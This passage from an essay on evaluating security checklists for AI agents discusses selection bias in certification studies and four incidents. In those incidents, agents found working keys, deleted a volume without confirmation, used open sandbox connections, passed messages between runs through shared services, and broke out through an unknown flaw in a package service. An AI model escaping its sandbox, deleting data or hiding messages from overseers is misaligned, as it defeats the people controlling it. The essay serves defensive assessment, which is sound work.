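Comparing breach rates at companies with and without the certificate can mislead, because companies choose whether to apply and the careful ones may apply more often. Suppose companies with a security team have a 2% chance of a breach each year, companies without one have a 10% chance, and the certificate makes no difference. If companies with a security team are more likely to get the certificate, certified companies will still have a lower breach rate on average.

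| | With a security team | Without one | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 certified companies | 800 | 200 | 16 + 20 = 36 |
| 1,000 uncertified companies | 200 | 800 | 4 + 80 = 84 |

The certified companies have 57% fewer breaches, even though the certificate did nothing to prevent them. The comparison can also be biased in the opposite direction, because companies with better monitoring discover breaches that others miss.

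A fairer study would compare companies that had to get certified because a large customer suddenly demanded it with similar companies whose customers didn't. Anyone who evaluates a checklist for agents will face the same difficulty, because teams that test their sandboxes every month are likely to be good at security in many other ways.

### Do checklists reward paperwork?

Critics object that checklists encourage organisations to collect documents instead of improving security, and that the threats on these checklists are always out of date. The four cases give both complaints some support.

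PocketOS had a backup feature, written safety rules, and a coding tool whose maker advertised guardrails. Anthropic had stated in its prompt that there was no internet access. OpenAI had validated its sandbox. An auditor who asked only for documents could have passed all three companies. For old threats, AISI was relying on a judgement it had made about weaker models. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

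The reply is that a requirement with a test doesn't reward paperwork, because the tester has to try the forbidden thing and see what happens. How well that reply holds up depends on what the tests would have found:

| Case | Harmless test | Likely result beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Search everything the agent can read for working keys | Fails. The key was in a file |
| PocketOS | Use that key to delete a test volume | Fails. The volume disappears without a question |
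| Anthropic | Connect to a test server from inside the sandbox | Fails. The connection was open |
| AISI | Contact a site that the task doesn't need | Fails, but AISI had chosen open access, so the result would have surprised nobody |
| OpenAI | Leave a marker through one run's shared services and look for it in another | Fails. Agents could leave messages without exploiting a flaw |
| OpenAI | Connect directly to the internet from the sandbox | Passes. The agents needed unknown flaws to get out |

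The reply is convincing for PocketOS and Anthropic, because neither failure required a clever model and an afternoon of testing would probably have exposed both. The failure at AISI came from a deliberate decision, which a test can't correct. A test can only show the result to someone who must approve the decision again.

The second complaint applies most strongly to OpenAI's case, because no fixed test can look for a flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI responds that every security objective needs several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. But its own sandbox and network limits weren't independent in practice, because both relied on the package service working properly.

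An assessor can test for that kind of dependence without predicting the flaw. The assessor assumes that the untrusted code has taken over the package service, then logs in to the service and tries to reach a test server that has nothing to do with packages. The service would presumably have failed this test in May, weeks before any of the damage, because OpenAI's agents could make it contact arbitrary sites. The fix is a separate firewall that lets the service reach only the sites it downloads from. Every proxy, credential broker and log store that untrusted code can connect to should be tested the same way.
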